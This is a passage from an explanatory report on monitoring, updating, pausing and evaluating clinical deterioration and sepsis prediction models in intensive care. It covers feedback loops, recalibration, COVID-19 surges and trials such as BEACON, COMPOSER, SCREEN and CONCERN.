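Staff took a lactate sample within four hours of 74% of new circulatory alerts, compared with 60% of randomly chosen times in the same patients. After adjustment for the time since the last test, the rate of testing was 1.84 times as high after an alert (confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62). The alerts may have prompted the tests, or doctors may have independently noticed the same deterioration that triggered the alerts. If alerts do prompt tests, they could also affect the model's next scores, because a fresh lactate result seems to raise the estimated risk.

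**Differences between groups.** The AUROC for circulatory failure was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. For respiratory failure, it was 0.87 for women and 0.89 for men, and it fell from 0.97 in patients under 50 to 0.82 in those aged 65 or over. The log contains no explanation for these gaps, and only 64 of the 212 admissions were of women.

The team measured the gap between the sexes in 18-day periods to see whether it was growing. They kept a running total of how far the gap exceeded its starting level, less a small allowance for chance. This method, called CUSUM, can detect a modest but lasting change that no single period would reveal. In early February 2026 the gap for circulatory failure reached 0.311, and the running total briefly passed its warning level. Each period included about ten women, so a few unusual patients could have caused the spike, and Noori and colleagues think this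 likely. Other ICUs will have the same difficulty and may need to pool a year of data or combine several units before they can judge a gap.

### The BEACON trial has no results yet

The alerts in Bern are part of a randomised trial. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *ICU Background Early Awareness for Critical deterioratiON (BEACON)* describes four ICU sub-units, two with BEACON and two without, which swap after a set period and a two-week gap. The planned enrolment is 1,962 patients. The main outcome combines several results, and the trial's stated aim is to test whether the alerts reduce deaths within 28 days and the severity of organ failure.

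No results have appeared. According to BiotechHunter's *ICU Background Early Awareness for Critical deterioratiON*, main data collection runs until May 2027 and the study ends in November 2027. The registry entry still lists the trial as not yet enrolling, although Noori and colleagues used data from its patients.

*A study on intensive care early event prediction*, by Burger, Pasquier and colleagues, reports early results suggesting that models of this kind predict organ failure better than ICU clinicians do. That makes a benefit more plausible, but only the trial can show whether patients do better when clinicians see the alerts. The team seems to have changed the rule on admission alerts during the trial, so the trial's result will probably combine two versions of the system.

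### When good care makes the model look wrong

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would have an event without treatment, and misses another ten who would. Its positive predictive value is 40% and its sensitivity is 80%. If staff act on the alerts and prevent ten of the 40 events, the measured positive predictive value falls to 30% and the measured sensitivity to 75% (30 of 40). The monitoring figures have worsened even though the model is unchanged and ten patients are better off. A hospital that raised the alert threshold in response would lose some of the benefit.

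Acting on a prediction can also make it look correct. In an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a patient gets a high score for risk of death, the team therefore gives less treatment, and the patient dies.

Retraining can make the problem worse. For the ten patients whose events staff prevented, the EHR shows dangerous measurements and no event, so a model trained on their records may underestimate the danger of such measurements. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with data from ICU patients in Boston and New York. They trained a model on one period of the Boston data to predict death and simulated its use in the next period. Then they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival for some of the patients whom the model had correctly flagged, and retrained it.

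In a simulation where only 5% of correct alerts prevented a death, one round of retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of deaths, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so the model would wrongly flag 730 of every 1,000 survivors instead of 560. The simulation also assumed that 1% of patients whom the model correctly rated as low risk would die because staff neglected them, so prevented deaths may not account for the whole fall in performance.

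Using one model can also distort the data another relies on. In the New York data, 404 of 1,074 deaths followed kidney injury, so a model that helps staff prevent kidney injury changes which patients die. In the published version of the study, a model that predicts death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity after a kidney injury model was in use, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

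Vaid and colleagues tried retraining without the patients whose care a prediction had changed, or with an added input that marked those patients. Both methods helped, but neither fully restored the specificity. Both also require a record of which alerts staff acted on, which is a strong reason to log this from the first day.

Another approach is to withhold a random share of alerts and measure accuracy on those patients. If the software withholds one alert in ten, each withheld alert counts as ten in the calculation. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) tested random selection in a simulation of alerts about unnecessary laboratory tests, where withholding an alert does little harm. In an ICU, it could do serious harm. It would also provide too few cases, because only about five of the 48 events that the example unit's model flags each year would fall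 into the withheld group. Several hospitals could instead compare units that receive alerts with units where the model runs but staff don't see its output.

### Recalibrating, retraining or replacing

If accuracy falls, the team should check the data feed before changing the model. For example, the Toronto ultrasound model's accuracy recovered when the researchers corrected the file format.

Recalibration adjusts the risk scores without changing the order of patients. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for a group of patients, but only 20% of them have the event. The odds are 0.43 at 30% and 0.25 at 20%, so the team multiplies every patient's odds by 0.58. A predicted risk of 60% then becomes 47%. If the alert threshold was 50%, the hospital has to lower it to 37% to keep alerting for the same patients.

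Retraining fits the model again on newer data and can change how it ranks patients by risk. Replacement swaps in a different model, which may use other inputs or a different definition of the event it predicts.

| Remedy | When it fits | Data needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair an input | A code, unit or test kit has changed | A few days of checks | Another fault remains |
| Recalibrate | The ranking is still good, but risks are too high or too low | Relatively little | Hides a broken input |
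| Retrain | The ranking has worsened | Much more, plus a new silent run | Learns from outcomes that alerts have changed |
| Replace | Treatment or the definition of the event has changed, or retraining has failed | As for any new model | Staff have to learn a new system |

Recalibration is often enough to correct a model in intensive care. In *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026) studied 25,344 admissions to 34 Polish ICUs between 2010 and 2020. They repeatedly fitted a model on earlier patients and tested it on later ones. The model still ranked patients well and gave each risk factor about the right weight, but in the last period it overestimated the risk of death. Correcting the overall level of predicted risk would fix that. The Boston kidney injury model, whose AUROC fell sharply after a change of record system,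 needed more than recalibration, which cannot improve how a model ranks patients.

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* also favours recalibration, the simpler method. Every updating strategy performed better than leaving the model unchanged, and refitting never did better than recalibration, though it often needed far more data. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a kidney injury model that researchers monitored for six years after its development, retraining it once and recalibrating it twice. The updated model was better calibrated than the original, which overestimated the risk.

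Updating a model more often does not necessarily improve it. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a study of emergency department triage, the average AUROC over six years was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that calibration error did not clearly grow over the years at the hospitals it covered. A hospital can therefore update a model when monitoring shows a need.

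The trigger for updating a model should suit the size of the unit. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a survival model for hospitalised COVID-19 patients that was updated whenever its calibration error over the last 2,000 patients exceeded 0.03. An ICU with 1,000 admissions a year would take two years to reach that number.

After any update, the team has to check again how well the model works for each patient group. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed three models that predict complications after surgery, using data from 1.7 million operations on US veterans. Updates that kept the models accurate overall sometimes narrowed the gaps between men and women or between Black and White patients, and sometimes widened them.

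### When to switch the model off

A hospital should agree before go-live on what will make it stop the alerts, because once a problem appears, people may have a stake in keeping the model. The numbers below are starting points for the 24-bed unit, which expects 32 alerts a day.

**Pause at once**, on the decision of the ICU doctor in charge or the model steward, if:

- scores appear against the wrong patient
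- an important input is missing or wrong for more than a fifth of beds for an hour
- the unit gets more than 64 alerts in a day without an obvious reason, such as several very sick arrivals.

The team should pause the model pending a review if the share of true alerts stays below the agreed minimum for two quarters, after allowing for events that staff prevented. It should also pause the model if staff respond to fewer than half the alerts, or if the model misses clearly more events in one group of patients than in others.

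A hospital should retire a model if recalibration and retraining have failed, a proper study finds no benefit, nobody can name a decision that the alerts change, or the hospital can no longer pay for the monitoring.

Pausing a model is not a drastic step. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Hospitals also retire tools for reasons other than accuracy. Mahaska Health, a one-hospital system in Iowa, dropped AI pilots that had not proved useful in daily work or that its EHR vendor was likely to duplicate, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*.

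When the alerts stop, the screen should show that they are off. The steward should also ask whether staff have dropped any checks since the model went live because they relied on it. If the fault allows, the model can keep running without alerting staff, so the team can test a repair and see how many events staff now catch without it.

### When the EHR goes down

A broken data feed is dangerous if the model keeps scoring. With a model like BEACON, every patient's laboratory results would grow older together, and the whole unit could appear to be getting safer. A workable procedure for downtime is:

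1. **Blank the scores.** If no new data arrive for 15 minutes, the software replaces every score with "no score" and the time of the last good one.
2. **Tell the unit.** The nurse coordinating the shift announces that the model is off. Bedside monitors usually keep working, and their alarms still apply.
3. **Review by hand.** A doctor sees every patient who had an alert in the previous 12 hours, then checks the rest at fixed times. The unit keeps a printed sheet with this routine and the phone numbers to call.
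4. **Catch up before restarting.** When the EHR returns, staff enter the values they wrote on paper, with the times of measurement. Alerts stay off until IT staff have compared a sample of the model's inputs with the charts.
5. **Send only current alerts.** The software recalculates the scores, but does not notify staff about a risk that has already passed.
6. **Mark the gap in the log.** MedLog can store records locally while the network is down and send them later. The team leaves the downtime out of its accuracy figures and out of any retraining data.

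## What the COVID-19 pandemic did to models in use

COVID-19 disrupted prediction models in several ways at once in the spring of 2020. Nurses had more and sicker patients and dropped work that could wait, and many of their colleagues were new to the unit. The patients differed from those the models had learned from, and the IT staff who maintained the models had other urgent jobs. Such a surge can disrupt a model for months, compared with hours for a computer outage.

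### More patients and less experienced staff

In England, the sickest ICU patients normally have one nurse each. *How COVID-19 has affected staffing models in intensive care*, based on interviews with 14 regional critical care leaders and policy makers, reported that some areas expanded their ICU beds up to threefold in the first wave. HSJ's *ICU nurse-to-patient ratio of 1:6 recommended for covid-19 crisis* reported that health officials told London hospitals to plan for one critical care nurse per six patients, supported by two non-specialist nurses and two healthcare assistants.

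That was a planning figure. Jeitziner, Moser and colleagues reported measured ratios in *Critical care staffing ratio and outcome of COVID-19 patients*, using records from 17 Swiss ICUs between March and May 2020. The median number of patients per nurse rose from 1.0 to a peak of 2.4, and the number per doctor from 4.0 to 6.8. They found no link between staffing and deaths in the ICU, but their estimate for a doubling of patients per nurse ranged from 15% lower odds of death to 93% higher, so serious harm remains possible.

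In 12 English ICUs, registered nurses' hours per patient per day rose from 27.0 before the pandemic to 31.2 in its first year and 34.2 in its second, according to *ICU Staffing and Patient Outcomes in English Hospital Trusts* by Nwanosike, Griffiths and colleagues. One nurse at a bedside around the clock provides 24 hours. Hospitals raised the hours by moving in nurses from other departments. Patients also needed more care, since the average time on advanced breathing support doubled from about 2.5 days to about 5. The yearly averages don't show the worst weeks, and they count an hour from a newly arrived nurse the same as an hour from an experienced ICU nurse of the same grade.

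At the pandemic's peak, support staff, nurses without an ICU qualification and other professionals made up as much as 70% of staff in English ICUs, according to NIHR, the UK's public funder of health research. *A Survey into the Workforce utilised to Support Critical Care Units* (Baldwin and Platten, 2020) covers 413 redeployed staff and 44 senior ICU nurses. One operating theatre worker had two hours of basic training and one shift of shadowing, then took charge of a ventilated patient every shift. A senior nurse described 60 to 70 extra staff on day shifts and very few at night or on weekends. These are individual comments, and many other respondents felt well supported.

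New staff are a problem for a prediction model because they have never seen its alerts. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians who had recently used the TREWS sepsis system were more likely to respond promptly, and a nurse on a second ICU shift has no such practice. Some newcomers could not have seen a score at all, because military staff sent to English ICUs had no access to patient records, according to the interviews with regional leaders. *Critical Care Surge Capacity to Respond to the COVID-19 Pandemic in Italy* describes how the hospital in Novara had to train incoming staff to use its electronic records as well as to care for ventilated patients.

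Hiring experienced nurses takes time. The New York hospital described in *Community Hospital Response to COVID-19 Outbreak* hired 41 travel nurses, but the first could not start until five days after the hospital's daily new cases peaked.

### Data entry and technical support

*Quantifying and Visualizing Nursing Flowsheet Documentation Burden in Acute and Critical Care* (2018) found that ICU nurses each made 633 to 689 manual entries in a 12-hour shift, about one a minute. Typing in the nine bedside values for NAVOY Sepsis every hour would add about 18 minutes a shift for a nurse with one patient and 43 minutes for a nurse with 2.4 patients, the peak ratio in Switzerland.

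Nurses are likely to skip this typing first. *Care Perceptions in two ICU Nursing Care Delivery Models* reports that overloaded ICU nurses treat unstable patients first and delay or omit clinical records. They would probably give a prediction tool's form even lower priority than the official record. One senior nurse in Baldwin and Platten's survey also said her hospital had removed the unit's clerical staff, which significantly affected the nurses.

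Some hospitals formally cut the charting they required. *EHR Documentation Frequency Changes Across the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports that nurses' charting increased with the pandemic, then fell significantly once the hospital introduced a reduced "Surge" version, mostly in items unrelated to how ill the patient was. That reduction should do little harm to a model built on vital signs, but cuts can affect other inputs. At one hospital, a notice to staff titled *Inpatient Nursing Documentation Changes During COVID19* cut the scoring of patients' risk of falls and pressure sores from once a shift to once every 24 hours, so a model that uses those scores would often receive older values. Reduced charting can also save little time. Asante, a US health system, found that its disaster charting saved nurses on medical and surgical wards 18 minutes a shift, while staff in some other departments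 spent longer in the record.

The loss of technical staff to pandemic work is the least measured of these problems. In *Health IT Implementation and the Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, hospital IT workers described heavy pressure to learn and deliver new systems quickly. One COVID-19 dashboard project stopped and restarted a year later, by which time clinicians needed something different. *Better together* reports that informatics staff at UC San Diego turned to COVID-19 screening, laboratory testing protocols and reporting tools. The people who would normally notice that a sepsis model had stopped receiving lactate results may therefore be busy with pandemic reporting.

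### Sepsis alerts in 24 US hospitals

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) examined the original Epic Sepsis Model's scores for inpatients at four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They lined up the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case and counted one alert per patient for each day the score reached 6 out of 100.

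| Week | Inpatients | Alerts a day | Alerts per 100 inpatients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9 |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9 |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11 |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15 |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21 |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23 |

Between the first row and the fifth, alerts rose by 43%, while the number of inpatients fell by 35% because hospitals had cancelled planned surgery. Alerts per patient therefore rose to about 2.2 times their earlier level. The increase was fairly consistent among larger hospitals and varied more among smaller ones.

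If each nurse also had twice as many patients, the alerts per nurse would rise about 4.4 times. A ward nurse would go from one alert every two days with five patients to two a day with ten. The researchers did not record staffing, so the doubling of patients per nurse is an assumption, and the English ICU figures show that it did not happen everywhere. They counted at most one alert per patient per day, which may undercount what nurses saw if a hospital's software repeated its alerts.

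### Why Michigan paused the alerts

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. In the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the study, said nurses had reported that the number of alerts felt "untenable". The hospital acted on those reports before the researchers had counted the alerts.

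*Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a later review of a different field, goes further and attributes the shutdown to the model's failure to adapt to a changed mix of patients. That may be true, but Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their study can't show it.

The absence of healthier surgical patients cannot by itself explain the rise in alerts. It would have raised the share of inpatients with alerts to about 14% but left the daily total at 953. Instead, there were at least 410 more alerts a day. These could have come from patients who had sepsis, or from patients without it whose fever, fast breathing and low oxygen triggered the model.

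An invented example shows how much those two possibilities differ. Suppose that before the pandemic the model flagged 60% of patients with sepsis and 7% of the others. Both pandemic columns match the observed number of alerts.

| Per 1,000 inpatients | Before | Pandemic: more sepsis | Pandemic: more false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 45 | 255 | 45 |
| Alerts | 94 | 205 | 205 |
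| True alerts | 27 | 153 | 27 |
| Positive predictive value | 29% | 75% | 13% |

In the "more sepsis" column, the model performs as well as before, but the hospital has far more sick patients. In the last column, dataset shift has made the model worse, so it wrongly flags 19% of patients without sepsis instead of 7%. What actually happened was probably somewhere in between. To find out, a hospital would have to check which flagged patients had sepsis.

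Even that check would be difficult, because severe COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. An alert for such a patient may be correct but of little use. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals built their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, and antibiotics don't treat a virus.

The pause was reasonable in any case, since even accurate alerts are no use to nurses who can't answer them. Nobody has reported how many sepsis cases Michigan's staff recognised later than they would have with the alerts on, so the harm from the pause is unknown.

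The change was unusually fast. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested an ICU sepsis model trained on patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, 11 with sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008–2010. That drift took nearly a decade, whereas the share of inpatients with alerts in the 24 hospitals more than doubled in three weeks.

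### A COVID-19 model that kept working

Johns Hopkins introduced a new model in the middle of the pandemic and kept it running. *Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system* (Hinson, Klein and colleagues, 2022) describes its use in five emergency departments for adults with confirmed or suspected COVID-19. The model predicted whether a patient would need critical care within 24 hours or hospital care within 72 hours, to help doctors decide whom to admit.

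The team trained and tested the model on 21,452 emergency visits from March to November 2020 and began a silent run on 25 November. The first department began using the model 13 days later, and the last in February 2021. The silent run covered 4,322 visits, and 406 of those patients met the criteria for critical care, some before the doctor's decision. An ICU with 80 events a year would take about five years to reach that number.

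| AUROC | Archived data | Silent run | After go-live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical care within 24 hours | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Hospital care within 72 hours | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The model's accuracy fell when it moved from archived to live data, as often happens, and then held steady. Several design choices probably limited the pandemic's effect on the model.

The model used 39 inputs that emergency staff already recorded, such as vital signs, oxygen treatment and routine blood tests, so staff had nothing extra to type. When choosing the inputs, the developers considered how reliable each live feed was. The model accepted "no result yet" as a value for a blood test, so it could score patients whose results had not come back. It recalculated the risk whenever new data reached the EHR.

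Doctors saw a risk level from 1 to 10 at the top of the screen where they ordered admission or discharge. It did not interrupt them, so a rise in high-risk patients would not have caused many more alerts. The prediction also informed a decision that doctors had to make for every patient anyway, and a clinician trained them before the model went into use.

The model was trained on pandemic patients, so it did not have to adapt to COVID-19. It also covered suspected cases, which mattered because only 45% of the patients who tested positive had their result by the time the doctor decided. Breathing rate and oxygen needs influenced the predictions much more than infection status did. Hinson and colleagues think this reliance on direct signs of illness is one reason the model stayed accurate as treatments, vaccines and the virus changed. They checked performance frequently and sent reports to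 clinical and IT leaders at each hospital.

It is unclear whether patients benefited. Deaths within 24 hours among the highest-risk patients fell from 6.7% before go-live to 2.9% after. The researchers describe total mortality as unchanged, although deaths within 24 hours among all patients also fell, from 0.7% to 0.4%. There was no comparison group, and COVID-19 treatment improved between the two periods, so they do not attribute the fall in deaths to the model. The model went live nine months into the pandemic, so this example offers little evidence about the first wave. Emergency department staff make one main decision per visit, so an ICU model that scores patients for days would be harder to run in the same way.

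### What the pandemic did to research

Hospitals moved research staff to COVID-19 studies. At the UK hospital trust studied in *The organization and impacts of clinical research delivery workforce redeployment*, the COVID-19 research team grew from one nurse to 22 people, who had to set up new studies within days. Staff who move to such a team can no longer recruit patients or check data for other trials.

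Trials already under way had to change their plans. SCREEN, a large trial of sepsis alerts on hospital wards, extended two of its two-month periods to three months and excluded data from wards while they served as ICUs, according to Critical Care Reviews. Because the trial turned on alerts in a few more wards at each step, the pandemic affected patients with and without alerts unequally, and the analysis had to account for that.

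Results from the pandemic years may not hold in normal years. For example, the randomised trial of NAVOY Sepsis took place in a unit that was treating COVID-19 patients. If many of them developed organ failure in a similar way, sepsis may have been easier or harder to predict than usual. Singh advises researchers who test models on data from this period to interpret their results in the context of the pandemic.

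The pandemic is most likely to distort before-and-after studies. If the "before" period falls in the first wave and the "after" period in 2021, patients may do better simply because doctors had learned how to treat COVID-19. Pandemic data can also distort a retrained model, so hospitals should fit it with and without the 2020–2021 records and keep whichever version does better on recent patients.

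### A plan for the next surge

A hospital can prepare for a surge during a quiet period. The numbers below are suggestions for the earlier example of a 24-bed ICU, which normally gets 32 alerts a day and has one nurse for every two patients.

1. **Use only automatic inputs.** If a model can't run without values that staff type into it, the unit should plan to switch it off when a surge begins. Before managers relax charting rules, someone should check the list of each model's inputs, so that the hospital doesn't stop recording one of them by accident.

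2. **Set alert limits per nurse as well as per unit.** If alerts per patient rise 2.2 times, the unit gets about 70 a day. With four patients per nurse, each nurse would get about six a shift instead of between one and two. A rule that pauses alerts only when nobody can explain a jump is no help here, because everyone can explain it. The limit should apply whatever the cause, for example three alerts per nurse per shift.

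3. **Decide in advance what happens at the limit.** The team can raise the alert threshold to a level it has already tried on stored scores, or stop the interruptions and only display the score in the EHR, as Johns Hopkins did on the screen where doctors ordered admission or discharge. If neither brings the load down, it should pause the alerts. As in any other pause, the model should keep running silently.

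4. **Name one person on every shift who may switch the alerts off.** Wong and colleagues regard being able to assess and disable AI alerts quickly as a responsibility of any health system that uses them. The person should be a senior nurse or doctor on the unit, with a deputy, and should be able to do it without waiting for IT staff, who may be busy or ill. Nurses should know whom to tell when the alerts become unmanageable.

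5. **Choose who gets the alerts when teams change.** A Norwegian plan for a temporary ICU, in *A temporary hospital intensive care unit*, puts three to five nurses, most of them from other departments, under one ICU nurse. Sending every alert to the ICU nurse spares the newcomers, but it can overload her. At London's planned ratio she would have six patients instead of one, and with 2.2 times the alerts per patient her total would be 13 times the normal number. A newcomer could instead check the patient's vital signs first, using a one-page guide, and call her only if something has changed.

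6. **Recheck the model when the patient mix changes.** Triggers could include a new disease, the cancellation of planned surgery, or the conversion of a ward into an ICU. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* tested software that looks for changes in patient data over a rolling 14 days, including the start of the pandemic. Daily alert counts may give an earlier warning, since alerts in the 24 hospitals took only three weeks to more than double per patient. Two clinicians should then read the records of about 50 flagged patients. If a quarter of the alerts prove correct, the margin of error is 12 percentage points, which is enough to tell a positive predictive value of 75% from one of 13%. Clinicians who are isolating at home could do this work.

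The team should repeat the check when the surge ends, before restoring the old threshold, because patients, staffing and charting may not return to what they were.

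## Designing studies that show whether a deployed model helps

A hospital can connect a model, respond to its alerts and monitor its accuracy without learning whether patients do better because of it. To find out, it has to estimate how patients would have done without the alerts. Study designs make this estimate in different ways, and the published results depend heavily on the design.

### Five designs

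| Design | What researchers compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | The same units before and after go-live | Other changes over the same period look like effects of the model |
| Individual randomisation | Patients in the same unit, with and without alerts | The same staff treat both groups |
| Cluster randomisation | Whole units with and without alerts | Needs many units, because patients in one unit tend to have similar outcomes |
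| Stepped-wedge | Units that start using alerts on random dates until all have them | Patients with alerts come later, on average, than patients without |
| Crossover of units | Each unit with itself, as it switches between alerts and no alerts | Habits that staff learn from the alerts may outlast them |

Before-and-after studies are the cheapest and most common design. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, warned that events coinciding with a system's launch can strongly distort their results, and chose a stepped-wedge design instead. The New Jersey study of automatic rapid response calls on wards has this problem because the hospitals improved their response teams at the same time.

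A comparison group from the same period helps show whether a model caused a change in outcomes. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review, describes a Canadian study of CHARTwatch, a model that warns of deterioration on medical wards. The researchers compared 13,649 general medicine admissions before and after the alerts began, and also followed 8,470 admissions to specialty wards without the alerts. If deaths had fallen equally on both kinds of ward, the cause would probably have been something other than CHARTwatch.

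Comparing patients by how quickly clinicians answered an alert gives much weaker evidence. At Johns Hopkins, patients whose sepsis alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an 18.7% lower adjusted risk of dying in hospital. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* rates that study at serious risk of bias, because clinicians probably respond faster on well-staffed shifts and to patients who are more clearly infected. Both could affect survival even without an alert.

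### When the same staff treat both groups

Randomising individual patients makes the two groups similar at the start, but the same ICU doctors and nurses usually look after both. A doctor who sees alerts for half the patients may learn which patterns precede the alerts and start looking for those patterns in the other half. This effect, called contamination, makes a useful model look less useful than it is.

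If staff apply what they learn from a model's alerts to patients in the control group, a trial needs many more patients to detect the model's benefit. Suppose alerts cut deaths from 20% to 18%, but the control group's death rate also falls, to 19%, because of what staff have learned. The measured difference is then one percentage point instead of two, and the trial needs nearly four times as many patients to detect it.

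Contamination can also exaggerate a benefit. If a nurse has one patient with an alert and a control patient without one, time spent on the first may leave less time for the second. The control patient then does worse than in a unit with no model, and the gap between the groups widens.

Randomising whole units avoids much of this, as long as staff and patients don't move between units. In CoMET, a trial outside intensive care, only some beds displayed a model's risk estimates. In *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) rated the trial at high risk of bias because clinicians tended to move the patients they thought were sicker to the beds with the display.

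### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

COMPOSER is a neural network that predicts sepsis from EHR data at the University of California, San Diego. When a patient's data look unlike its training data, it labels the case indeterminate, which reduces false alarms. The alert goes to the nurse, who decides whether to call the doctor. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis seen in two emergency departments in the 705 days before COMPOSER went live with 1,152 seen there in the 145 days after.

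The COMPOSER study fitted a statistical model to data from the earlier period to estimate how deaths varied with season, severity of illness and other factors. It then used the model to forecast what would have happened without COMPOSER, rather than simply subtracting one death rate from the other.

| Patients with sepsis | Before | Forecast without COMPOSER | Observed with COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
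| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of recommended early care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Transferred to an ICU | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

The death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than forecast (confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 fewer deaths over five months. It was 0.8 points lower than in the earlier period, or about nine fewer deaths. More than half of the reported benefit therefore depends on the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. A rise is plausible because the five months ran from December to April, but nobody can check it without a comparison group. The earlier period also began in January 2021, when COVID-19 was still changing who came to hospital.

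The number of patients with sepsis rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day. Extra mild cases could account for some of the fall in the death rate, but the two groups had similar lactate levels and organ function when sepsis began, so they probably aren't the main explanation.

Boussina and colleagues found that deaths fell significantly at only one of their two sites, a hospital that serves many patients with little access to care elsewhere. Deaths did not change significantly at the other, a referral centre for complex cases. An ICU is more like the referral centre, since its patients are very ill and already closely monitored.

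Nurses received few alerts (1.65 per nurse per month) and dismissed only about 6% of them without giving a reason. Boussina and colleagues did not study patients who triggered an alert but did not have sepsis, so any harm from unnecessary antibiotics is unknown.

### SCREEN on hospital wards

Of the trials discussed here, SCREEN is the largest randomised test of sepsis alerts on wards. Its software used a fixed rule, not a prediction model, and sent an alert when a patient met at least two of the three qSOFA criteria (fast breathing, low blood pressure and reduced consciousness) within 12 hours. Nurses and doctors then followed a set routine for assessment and treatment. The trial ran in five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. The alerts were hidden on all wards at first, and groups of wards began to see them in random order, one group every two or three months.

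According to Critical Care Reviews, 937 of 29,442 patients with visible alerts (3.2%) died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 961 of 30,613 without (3.1%). Yet the adjusted relative risk of death was 0.85 (confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93), which means a 15% lower risk with alerts.

Both can hold because the patients with alerts came later on average, and later patients were sicker. COVID-19 was present at admission in 11.8% of the patients with alerts and 5.2% of those without. An invented example shows the arithmetic:

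| | Patients without alerts | Deaths | Patients with alerts | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early months | 20,000 | 480 (2.4%) | 10,000 | 204 (2.04%) |
| Late months | 10,000 | 400 (4.0%) | 20,000 | 680 (3.4%) |
| Total | 30,000 | 880 (2.9%) | 30,000 | 884 (2.9%) |

Within each period, alerts cut the risk of death by 15%. The totals are almost equal because two-thirds of the patients with alerts arrived in the months when more people were dying.

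Comparing patients within the same period is the right analysis for a stepped-wedge trial, but it usually assumes that time affects all wards alike, and COVID-19 may have filled some wards much faster than others. No ward had visible alerts in the first period and all of them did in the last, so the comparison depends on the periods in between. A physician writing for Sensible Medicine complained that the journal article never discussed the lack of any difference in the raw death rates.

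The size of the effect also needs explaining. The adjusted result implies one fewer death for every 206 patients, or about 143 fewer deaths among the patients with alerts. Within 12 hours, 14.4% of patients who triggered a visible alert received intravenous fluids, compared with 6.8% of those whose alert was hidden, a difference of roughly 330 patients. If fluids were the main cause, they would have saved about one life for every two extra patients treated, which is hard to believe. Earlier antibiotics or closer observation may have contributed, but some of the 15% effect probably comes from the adjustment.

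The alerts may also have harmed some patients. After adjustment, the odds with alerts were 1.24 times as high for an emergency call for a collapsed patient, 1.20 times as high for starting dialysis, and 1.30 times as high for a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, which antibiotics can cause. However, fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure.

Nurses also acknowledged alerts for 12.2% of the control patients who triggered one, although these alerts were supposed to stay hidden. One cause was that patients moved between wards. This contamination would make the alerts look less effective than they were.

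### CONCERN, a model built on nurses' worry

CONCERN predicts deterioration from the way nurses keep records. Nurses worried about a patient check more often and at unusual times, and the model turns those patterns into an hourly risk score, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. The care team sees a green, yellow or red marker.

The researchers randomised whole hospital units at two US health systems, covering 60,893 hospital stays. In a summary of the trial, Liu reports a 35.6% lower "instantaneous" risk of death in hospital when care teams saw the scores. This figure compares death rates at any given moment among patients who are still in hospital. It does not mean that 35.6% fewer patients died, so it isn't directly comparable with SCREEN's 15%.

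The early announcements also overstated one result. AMIA, the US association for health informatics, reported that stays were more than half a day shorter. The researchers later corrected the figure, and Yin and colleagues report that stays were 4% shorter after adjustment (ratio 0.96, confidence interval 0.93 to 0.99), or about six hours for a six-day stay.

CONCERN is stronger evidence for prediction models than COMPOSER because it compared randomised units over the same months. It is also an exception to the argument that a model should tell clinicians something they do not already suspect, since its scores reflect what nurses suspect but are shown to doctors who may not know. More patients had unplanned ICU transfers when the scores were displayed, which fits the idea that doctors acted sooner.

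The result needs repeating elsewhere, because the reported effect on deaths is large for an intervention as simple as a coloured marker. Models that learn from staff's measurement habits may also work poorly at other hospitals, as tests of ICU death models showed. The trial combined ordinary wards and ICUs, and Yin and colleagues found no separate estimate for patients outside intensive care, so ICU staff can't tell how much benefit to expect.

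### Other randomised trials outside intensive care

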